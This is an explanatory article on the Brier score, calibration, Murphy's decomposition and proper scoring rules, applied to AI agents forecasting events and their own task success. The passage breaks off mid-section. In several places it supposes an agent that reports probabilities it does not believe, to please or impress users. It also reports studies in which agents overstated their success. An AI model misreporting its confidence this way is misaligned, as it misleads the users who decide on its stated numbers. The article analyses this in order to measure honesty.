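# The Brier score as a measure of an agent's calibration and as evidence that its recorded predictions are honest

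## What is the Brier score, and what would it mean for a prediction to be honest?

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Meteorologists used the score first. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They mostly want to know how far they can rely on an agent's stated confidence. It is harder to use the score as evidence that the agent reported what it believed.

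### Forecasts, outcomes and records

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as 0.7 (or 70%) for rain tomorrow. Li, Li and Cong (2026) note in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that two models that give 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. The outcome is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a prediction is resolved once its outcome is known. A record is a stored list of predictions, each with its time, its stated probability and, later, its outcome.

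*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) describes such a record. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four AI agents searched the web for evidence and committed to probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The results therefore could not have been in the agents' training data. None of the four had a better Brier score than the betting market.

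A forecast of a football result is a prediction about the world, and AI systems have become good at these. ForecastBench compares them with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. By mid-2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but by a margin that chance could easily explain.

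An agent can also predict its own success, for instance whether the code it is about to write will work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail somewhat better than chance. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder programming tasks and asked for estimates before, during and after the work. The estimates came from a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. When reviewing finished code, agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average success probability of 73%, against a true rate of 35%. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 77% and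 22%.

Newer agents may be less overconfident than that. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task, and found that stated confidence matched success rates noticeably better in recent models.

An agent's forecast of a football match doesn't affect the result. But when an agent predicts whether it will succeed at its own task, the outcome depends partly on what it does next, and it may know things about its work that no outside observer knows.

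### The formula and its two conventions

For N resolved predictions, with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ, the Brier score is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A reported probability that misses the outcome by 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.01, while one that misses by 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81, 81 times as large.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, and one complaint was that grading schemes changed the forecasts. A forecaster who understood the scheme could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by studying the weather, and so might predict "something other than what he thinks will occur". Brier wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to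 do this, and argued that probability forecasts made one possible. Under his score, a forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Brier therefore designed the score partly to encourage honest reporting, and there is a proof that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Brier's paper summed the squared differences over every category of outcome, but the form now usual for yes-or-no events counts only the event itself. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain, and it rains. The original form gives (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, and the modern form gives (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. With two categories, the original score is always double the modern one, so it ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The paper's example of ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19, would score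 0.095 in the modern form.

The summed form is natural for three or more categories. A forecast of 0.5 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if the team wins. Giving one third to each result always scores 0.67, so scores from three-way football forecasts can't be compared directly with scores from yes-or-no questions. Rabanser and colleagues use another variant, 1 minus the score, so that higher is better.

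### A record of ten predictions

Suppose an agent makes ten predictions. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to five events, four of which happen, and 0.3 to five others, one of which happens.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Number of predictions | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
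| All | | 10 | | 1.70 |

Dividing 1.70 by 10 gives a Brier score of 0.17. Nearly half of the 1.70 comes from one prediction, which gave a probability of 0.9 to an event that did not happen. If the event had happened, the score would have been 0.09, even though the agent would have made the same ten predictions for the same reasons. With a record this short, much of the score is therefore luck.

### What to compare a score with

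Whether 0.17 is a good score depends on the questions. The usual yardstick is a forecaster who ignores the content of every question and always states the same number. If a share b of the events in a set occurs (the base rate), then always stating q scores

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

An agent that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, whatever the base rate b. If it always predicts b, it scores b(1 − b), the best score any constant prediction can get. If it always predicts 100%, it scores 1 − b, the share of events that did not happen. When the agent is predicting whether its own answers are correct, that share is its error rate.

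| Constant report | Base rate 35% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always the base rate | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Always 100% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Half of the events in the ten-prediction record happened, so its reference score is 0.25, and its score of 0.17 is an improvement on that. An agent that gets 90% of easy tasks right and predicts success with certainty on all of them scores 0.10. That looks better than 0.17, but its predictions contain no information about which tasks it will fail. An agent that gave 73% to every task in a set where 35% succeed would score about 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% to every task. Meteorologists often express the comparison with the reference as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the score to its reference. For the ten predictions it is 1 − 0.17/0.25, or 0.32.

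Li and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can change how a Brier score is interpreted. They gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search access or other information. On the more recent questions, always stating the base rate scored 0.216, and four Claude models did slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is modestly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50% but worse than always stating the base rate. Scores also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sports and 0.102 on geopolitics, though there were only 34 geopolitical questions.

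The base rate is an imperfect benchmark because nobody knows it in advance. It rained on three of the ten occasions in Brier's example, so the best constant forecast was 0.3, which scores 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale. Always forecasting a long-run average of 0.2 would have scored 0.44. A forecaster can therefore earn a little credit for expecting an unusually wet period, even if they can't tell which days will be wet.

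### Accurate, calibrated, honest and truthful

Four words that people use loosely for good predictions refer to different properties.

A prediction is accurate if the stated probability lies close to the outcome. An agent that gives 0.95 to an event that then happens has made an accurate prediction, perhaps by luck. The Brier score measures accuracy over a whole record.

Calibration, which accounts for only one part of a Brier score, is a property of a record of predictions, not of a single prediction. A record is calibrated if events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. A forecaster who says 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, although the forecasts never distinguish wet days from dry ones. The ten-prediction record is slightly miscalibrated, since events given 90% happened 80% of the time and events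 given 30% happened 20% of the time.

A prediction is honest if the agent reports the probability it believes. Suppose a coding agent believes its program has a 90% chance of working and writes 0.9, and the program fails. The prediction was honest, but its Brier score is 0.81 (lower is better). Now suppose the agent believes the chance is 40% but writes 0.9 to please its user, and the program works. That prediction was dishonest, but it scores 0.01, whereas an honest 0.4 would have scored 0.36. Dishonesty can therefore easily improve the score on a single prediction.

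In the everyday sense, a statement such as "The program passes all its tests" is truthful if it is true, whatever the speaker thought. The word "truthful" fits probabilities badly, because one dry day does not make "70% chance of rain" false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) say that truthfulness is checked against the world and honesty against the system's beliefs. They prefer truthfulness as a standard for AI, partly because a system that must be honest but gains by saying something false has an incentive to believe the falsehood.

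In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency, the match between forecasters' judgments and their forecasts, from quality, the match between forecasts and observations. Honesty is consistency in this sense, but the Brier score measures quality.

It is not obvious what "the probability it holds" refers to for a language model. Evans and colleagues take no firm position, but they expect a good account of an AI system's beliefs to predict what the system does when it acts competently, and to correspond to the computations behind its behavior. Barkan and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to the first condition, in which they offered models a series of programming contracts that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure, and asked each time for a success probability and a decision. The decisions roughly fitted the stated probabilities once the analysis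 accounted for each model's attitude to risk. This gives some support to treating the stated number as a belief the model acts on, but the support is limited because a model could also pick its decision to match the number it had just written.

Theoretical computer scientists also apply the word "truthful" to measures of forecasts. A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probability of the next event gets the best expected result by reporting it. The Brier score is truthful in this sense. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual measures of calibration are not, and they give an example that can be worked through by hand.

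Events come in blocks of three. The first has a 50% chance, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster who knows this says 0.5, 0 and 1. In a finite run, the 50% events will happen slightly more or less than half the time, so the honest forecaster looks a little miscalibrated. A strategic forecaster can avoid this by giving some false predictions. If the first event happens, it also says 0.5 for the second, which it knows will not happen. If the first does not happen, it says 0.5 for the third, which it knows will. Exactly half of its 0.5 predictions then come true, so its calibration is perfect. But its Brier score is twice as high as the honest forecaster's, because its squared errors add up to 0.50 per block instead of 0.25.

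*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a simpler argument against the same family of measures: replacing every report with the average of all the reports never makes the measured calibration worse. This literature treats the true probability as the honest report. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026), for example, defines the truthful strategy by the distribution that generates the outcomes. But an actual agent may be wrong about that distribution, and then its honest report differs from the correct one.

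The Brier score depends only on what an agent reports and what happens, not on what the agent believes. Two agents that report the same numbers for the same events get the same score, even if only one of them believes its numbers. How far, then, can a good score count as evidence that an agent reported what it believed?

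## How much of a Brier score is calibration?

Miscalibration accounts for only 0.01 of the ten-prediction record's score of 0.17. The rest depends on how uncertain the events were and how well the agent distinguished those that happened from those that did not. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the formula for this split in 1973, and it is now a standard tool for evaluating forecasts. The split matters for judging honesty because calibration is the easiest part of the score to get right, and an agent can be well calibrated while reporting probabilities it does not believe.

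### Uncertainty, reliability and resolution

To derive the formula, put all predictions with the same stated probability into one group. Group k has a share wₖ of the predictions, all stating the probability pₖ, and a fraction fₖ of its events happen. Within the group the agent is a constant forecaster, so the formula for constant forecasts gives the group's score:

fₖ(1 − fₖ) + (pₖ − fₖ)²

The Brier score of the whole record is the weighted average of the group scores:

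BS = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

The first sum is the reliability term, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Its best value is zero, although the name suggests that higher is better. The second sum is the refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. It is zero if each group contains only events that happened or only events that did not.

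The last step brings in the base rate b, which is the weighted average of the fₖ. Expanding the squares shows that

Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

and substituting this into the score gives Murphy's result:

BS = b(1 − b) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

The score equals uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. The uncertainty term b(1 − b) depends only on the events. The resolution term measures how much the frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate. It lowers the score because an agent whose groups differ in this way has separated likely events from unlikely ones.

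| Stated probability | Share of predictions | Observed frequency | Squared gap to stated probability | Squared gap to base rate (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For the ten predictions, the score is therefore 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shows that the reliability and resolution terms are also differences between ordinary Brier scores. Recalibrating the predictions means replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group, so 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. The recalibrated predictions have a Brier score of 0.16. The reliability term is the improvement from recalibrating, 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01. The resolution term is the improvement of the recalibrated predictions over a constant forecast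 at the base rate, 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

Miscalibration can make up much more of a score than this. The GPT-5.2-Codex code reviewers gave estimates that averaged 73% against a true rate of 35%, so their reliability term must be at least 0.38², or about 0.14, whatever the individual estimates were.

### What bins do to the estimates

The identity is exact when all the predictions in a group state the same probability. An agent that is free to write 0.62 or 0.635 may never use the same number twice, so analysts usually sort predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and treat each bin as a group with one average forecast. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) showed that the score then has two further terms, one for the variation of the forecasts within each bin and one for how far that variation tracks the outcomes. In the paper's example,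 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal scored 0.19. With all the forecasts in a single bin, reliability and resolution were both zero, so the three usual terms added up to 0.25 rather than 0.19.

Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time, and equally many events forecast at 80% happen 60% of the time. If both fall into one bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the reliability term is zero when it should be 0.04.

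Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If every prediction has its own bin, each observed frequency is 0 or 1. The reliability term then equals the entire Brier score, and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term. The agent appears to discriminate perfectly, and all of its error is counted as miscalibration, whatever it predicted.

Even with sensible bins, chance inflates the reliability term. If an agent says p on n occasions and p is exactly right, the observed frequency will usually differ a little from p, and the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/n. A perfectly calibrated agent that says 0.9 five times and 0.3 five times has an expected reliability term of 0.03, three times the ten-prediction record's 0.01. That 0.01 is the lowest value possible with these forecasts, because five events can't happen exactly 90% or 30% of the time. The slight miscalibration in the record is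 therefore no reason to think that the agent is miscalibrated.

Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that this bias is general. In finite samples, the standard method overestimates the reliability term, underestimates the uncertainty term, and can misestimate resolution in either direction. No decomposition is free of bias. The estimates also depend on the method used. Siegert analyzed 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The reliability term was about 0.022 with five bins, most of which contained six forecasts or fewer, and 0.010 with a smooth curve fitted by logistic regression instead. An estimate of miscalibration from a few dozen predictions is therefore very rough.

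### Two agents with the same score

Suppose half the events in a set happen. One agent gives every event 50% and scores 0.25. Another gives each event either 90% or 10%, and 70% of the events it gives 90% happen, as do 30% of the events it gives 10%. It is therefore right 70% of the time. Its squared error is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so it also scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

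The agent that always says 50% has reliability and resolution terms of 0. For the bolder agent, both terms are 0.04, so the penalty for overconfidence exactly cancels the credit for telling events apart.

The bolder agent is more useful than the one that always says 50%. Someone who has seen enough of the bolder agent's record can read its 90% as 70% and its 10% as 30%, and the corrected forecasts score 0.21. No such correction helps with the agent that always says 50%.

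*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the decomposition to compare AI agents with a prediction market. The agents and the market forecast the same questions, so the uncertainty term cancels. An agent's lead over the market is its advantage in resolution plus its advantage in reliability. If market prices are already close to calibrated, an agent can gain almost nothing on reliability, so it can beat the market only by better separating events that happen from those that don't.

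### Does a lower score mean better calibration?

Between the extremes of 0 and 1, an agent with a lower Brier score can be worse calibrated than one with a higher score. An agent that is certain every task will succeed, when 90% do, scores 0.10, with a reliability term of 0.01. An agent that says 50% about events that happen half the time scores 0.25 and is perfectly calibrated. Encyclopedia articles and research papers nevertheless often say that a lower score means better calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says that lower scores mean a well-calibrated model. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) correctly describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, and adds that the score also reflects accuracy.

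*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives counterexamples from simulations based on US health survey data. A predictor that gave each person's exact probability of being a smoker had a median score of 0.168. Another that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points scored 0.064. The flawed predictor scored better because only 7% of the people had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked, so osteoporosis was much easier to predict.

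Predictions with different kinds of error can also get the same score on the same events. In another of Hoessly's simulations, one set of predictions was always 0.1 too high, and another was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median score of 0.176. The constant error is miscalibration, so it increases the reliability term. The random errors mostly cancel out among predictions with the same stated value, so they have little effect on calibration and mainly reduce resolution.

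A lower score means better calibration if uncertainty and resolution stay the same. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, can never be larger than the Brier score, so miscalibration must be small at a score of 0.01 but could be large at 0.17.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC

Researchers who want to look at calibration or discrimination separately mostly use three other tools.

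A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the stated probability. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) calls the plot an empirical calibration curve, and a forecaster is well calibrated if the curve follows the diagonal. The ten-prediction record gives two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2), both 0.1 below the diagonal, so the agent's probabilities were too high at both levels. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and the resolution term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. The diagram shows the direction of the errors, which a single number can't, but it doesn't show how many predictions each point is based on unless the author marks this.

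The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance to the diagonal without squaring:

ECE = Σ wₖ|pₖ − fₖ|

The expected calibration error (ECE) for the ten predictions is 0.1. ECE is at least as large as the reliability term and at most the square root of that term. It is easier to interpret because it is in units of probability, but it has the same problems with bins, and a strategic forecaster can improve it by misreporting. It also doesn't measure discrimination.

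AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. The ten-prediction record has 25 such pairs. The event that happened had the higher probability in 16 of them and the same probability in 8, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. How ties are counted matters a lot for agents that use only a few round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print for AI agents counts ties as zero, which would give this record 0.64.

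Only the order of the probabilities affects AUROC. An agent could halve every probability it states and keep the same AUROC. If it gave 0.99 to every success and 0.98 to every failure, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, although a user would see near-certain predictions of success every time.

| Agent (half of the events happen) | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution term | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
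| Ten-prediction record | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% or 10%, right 70% of the time | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 70% or 30%, right 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 75% or 25%, always right | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last row follows an example in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023). The agent gives 75% to every event that happens and 25% to every event that does not. It has the worst ECE in the table and the best Brier score.

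In practice, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues, who found recent models better calibrated, also measured discrimination in 15 models, meaning how well a model's confidence separated the tasks it completed from those it failed. Discrimination generally improved too on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. But on GAIA, where agents browse the web and work with files to answer questions, it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

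*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* found something similar in people. In the 2026 experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practiced with predictions from an accurate AI and were then tested without it. Those who had seen the AI's cautious original probabilities lowered their average reliability term from 0.063 to about 0.04. Their resolution rose by only 0.01, not clearly more than in the groups that saw more confident or yes-or-no predictions. Most of the gain seems to have come from giving fewer extreme answers, which people can do without getting better at recognizing cancerous cells.

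### Why calibration alone is cheap

Predictions can be well calibrated just because they stay close to the average. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 language models to rate their own answers on several scales, then converted the ratings into success estimates and applied Murphy's decomposition. Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well but were poorly calibrated. Ratings of how pleasant the task was had a lower calibration error, but only because they stayed near the mean, and they were of little use for predicting failure.

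A forecaster who always predicts the base rate has perfect calibration and zero resolution, but must know the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random.

Randomness is essential to the result. If the forecaster's method is deterministic, an opponent who knows it and controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the forecaster cannot be calibrated. But if the forecaster chooses at random between, for example, 50% and 70%, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast it will be.

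*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that this is enough. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy, including any probabilities in it, could be calibrated by announcing the actual chance of rain each day, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a finite two-player game has a good reply to each of the other's strategies, and both can randomize, then that player also has a single randomized strategy that works against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the opponent.

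Hart also shows that N³ forecasts are enough for an expected ECE of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 forecasts for an error of 0.1 and a million for an error of 0.01. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but explicit procedures are also known, and some are very simple. The result was so surprising that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the first report and publication.

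An agent with a long, well-calibrated record could therefore know nothing about the events. It need not believe its forecasts either, since a forecaster who says 70% because of a random draw has not judged the chance of rain to be 70%. So good calibration is poor evidence of honesty unless there is reason to rule out such methods. A language model is unlikely to be running Foster and Vohra's procedure, but it could easily learn to give safe numbers near its average success rate.

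A good Brier score is harder to achieve than calibration. With a reliability term near zero, the ignorant forecaster will score about as well as someone who always states the base rate, but is not guaranteed to do better. Foster and Hart describe a town where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, although both are calibrated. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score rather than calibration alone.

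### Calibeating

The procedures that guarantee calibration ignore what the forecaster knows, so an expert who adopted one would become calibrated but lose the benefit of their expertise. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can have both calibration and expertise, and coined "calibeating" for beating another forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's reliability term.

The reliability term is easy to remove once the outcomes are known. If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecast was 70%, changing every 70% to 40%, and correcting every other stated value in the same way, reduces the term to zero. Resolution does not change because the groups stay the same. But the forecaster would need to know the outcomes in advance. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual decomposition overstates what recalibration can achieve, because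 it derives the correction from the same outcomes it uses to score it.

Foster and Hart's method uses only past forecasts and outcomes. Each time the original forecaster says 70%, the method replaces that forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster said 70%. They proved that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original reliability term. The guarantee holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even if an opponent chooses both, provided that the forecaster uses a limited set of values. For the agent that says 90% or 10% and is right 70% of the time, the method would soon produce forecasts close to 70% and 30%, and their Brier score would approach 0.21.

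The announced numbers are not always calibrated themselves, because past frequencies may keep drifting. Foster and Hart therefore give a second method, which adds randomization and guarantees calibration as well. They also extend the approach so that a single procedure can calibeat several forecasters at once.

Recalibration cannot create resolution. If an agent says 50% about everything, all its predictions fall into one group, and recalibration can at best move them close to the base rate. An agent that separates likelier events from less likely ones keeps its resolution even if the probabilities it gives them are badly wrong.

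The correction uses only past reports and their outcomes, not the agent's beliefs. It estimates from the record how often events reported at 90% happen, and replaces the 90% with that estimate. If an agent believes 70% but consistently writes 90% to impress its users, the method will correct its reports just as well as those of a sincerely overconfident agent. A developer who publishes the corrected numbers can therefore show a well-calibrated record for an agent that never reported its beliefs.

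## Why does the score favour reporting what one believes?

A developer can correct an agent's reported probabilities afterwards, but the choice of score affects which probabilities the agent has reason to report. An agent that wants to minimise its expected Brier score does best by reporting the probability it believes.

### The proof for one event

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability p, and reports r. It will score (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the score it expects is

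p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is the formula for constant forecasts, with the agent's belief in place of the base rate. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero if r = p and positive otherwise. Therefore, only the honest report minimises the expected score.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's own belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

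The proof holds even if the agent's belief is wrong. Suppose an agent believes 0.7 about events that happen half the time. Honest reports will score 0.29 on average, and reporting 0.5 would score 0.25. But the agent doesn't know this. It expects a report of 0.7 to score 0.21 and a report of 0.5 to score 0.25, so it still has a reason to be honest.

The argument extends to a whole record because the Brier score is an average of separate penalties. An agent's forecast for one event doesn't affect its penalty for another, so the agent does best by reporting its current belief each time.

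Many plausible scores do not favour an honest report over all others. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, an agent that believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from an honest report and only 0.30 from claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give a similar example for forecasts of continuous quantities in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They also discuss a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, in which the score depends only on whether the outcome was the one the forecaster rated most likely. Under that rule, an agent that believes 0.7 can report anything from 0.51 to 1 without changing its expected score.

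Even the skill score, which divides a Brier score by that of a reference forecast, is not proper in general. Suppose an agent makes a single prediction of rain, believes the chance is 0.5, and is scored against a reference forecast of 0.2. The reference scores 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Dividing by these scores makes an error on a dry day count 16 times as much as the same error on a wet day, so the agent gets its best expected skill score by reporting about 0.06. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

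### What a false report costs

Misreporting a belief by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Misreporting by 0.2 adds 0.04, and by 0.3 adds 0.09. The increase is the same whatever the belief, and whether the agent exaggerates or understates it.

The incentive against small exaggerations is therefore weak. An agent that believes 0.7 and writes 0.8 scores 0.05 better if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it does not, so it expects to score better 70% of the time. The average loss of 0.01 is hard to detect in a record, because the expected loss reaches twice its standard error only after more than 300 independent predictions like this one.

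The expected penalty for misreporting a belief grows with the square of the misstatement because of how people use forecasts. Suppose each user of a coding agent has a threshold, and deploys the agent's code if the stated probability of success is above it. A user with a threshold of 0.75 gains 0.25 if the code works and loses 0.75 if it fails, so deploying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.75. An agent that believes 0.7 and writes 0.8 misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between those numbers. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is a tenth of the users, and they lose 0.05 each on average. Doubling the exaggeration misleads twice as many users and doubles their average loss, so the total loss quadruples.

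Gneiting and Raftery describe a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish that represents proper scores for yes-or-no events as weighted combinations of losses from simple decisions. In each decision, someone acts only if the forecast probability is above a certain threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight.

### The logarithmic score

The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

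| Report (belief 0.7) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty for a single prediction cannot exceed 1, so an agent that assigns 0.99 to an event that does not happen would add only about 0.02 to its penalty by assigning 0.9999 instead. The same change doubles the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, from 4.6 to 9.2.

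The choice of scoring rule matters for agents that claim to be nearly certain. An agent that reports 0.99 when it believes 0.9 adds 0.008 to its expected Brier score, the same amount as if it reported 0.59 when it believed 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, the first exaggeration adds about nine times as much to the expected penalty as the second. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single wrong prediction made with a probability of 0 or 1 makes the average for the whole record infinite.

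The two scores also differ in symmetry. Under the Brier score, believing 0.9 and writing 0.99 worsens the expected score by the same amount as believing 0.99 and writing 0.9. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that for yes-or-no events only a penalty based on the squared difference has this symmetry.

### Which scores are strictly proper?

An honest agent that believes an event has probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is an arch that rises from 0 at either end to 0.25 in the middle. An agent that reports 0.7 will score 0.49 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does, so its expected score, plotted against its belief, is a straight line from 0.49 at p = 0 to 0.09 at p = 1. This line is tangent to the arch at 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else, where the higher expected score is worse than the honest one. Every report has a tangent like this, so each report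 is best for exactly one belief, the belief equal to it.

Any other curve that bends downward throughout gives a strictly proper score in the same way. The penalty for reporting r is the height of the tangent at r, measured at p = 1 if the event happens and at p = 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score comes from a curve that is infinitely steep at both ends, so its penalties are unlimited. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild technical conditions, every strictly proper score has this form.

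Brier wanted a score that encouraged honesty, but he worked out only which forecast scores best if a forecaster gives the same one every time. The theory of such scores took decades to develop. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of a proper score to I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

In "Measures of the value of information" (1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the first general description of proper scores for events with finitely many outcomes. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) used convex analysis to generalize his result. Also in 1971, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

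A strictly proper score gives an agent a reason to find things out as well as to report its beliefs honestly, a second consequence of the arch that McCarthy's title points to. An agent that believes 0.5, for example, expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it could find out by research whether the chance is really 0.2 or 0.8, its expected score would improve to 0.16 whichever answer it found.

### Calibration measures can reward misreporting

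Measures of calibration alone can fail on both counts. Suppose an agent knows that two independent events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If it reports these numbers, each report falls in its own bin, where the observed frequency is 0 or 1. For the first event, the gap between report and frequency is 0.8 with probability 0.2 and 0.2 with probability 0.8, so it averages 0.32. The second event has the same average gap, so the expected calibration error (ECE) also averages 0.32.

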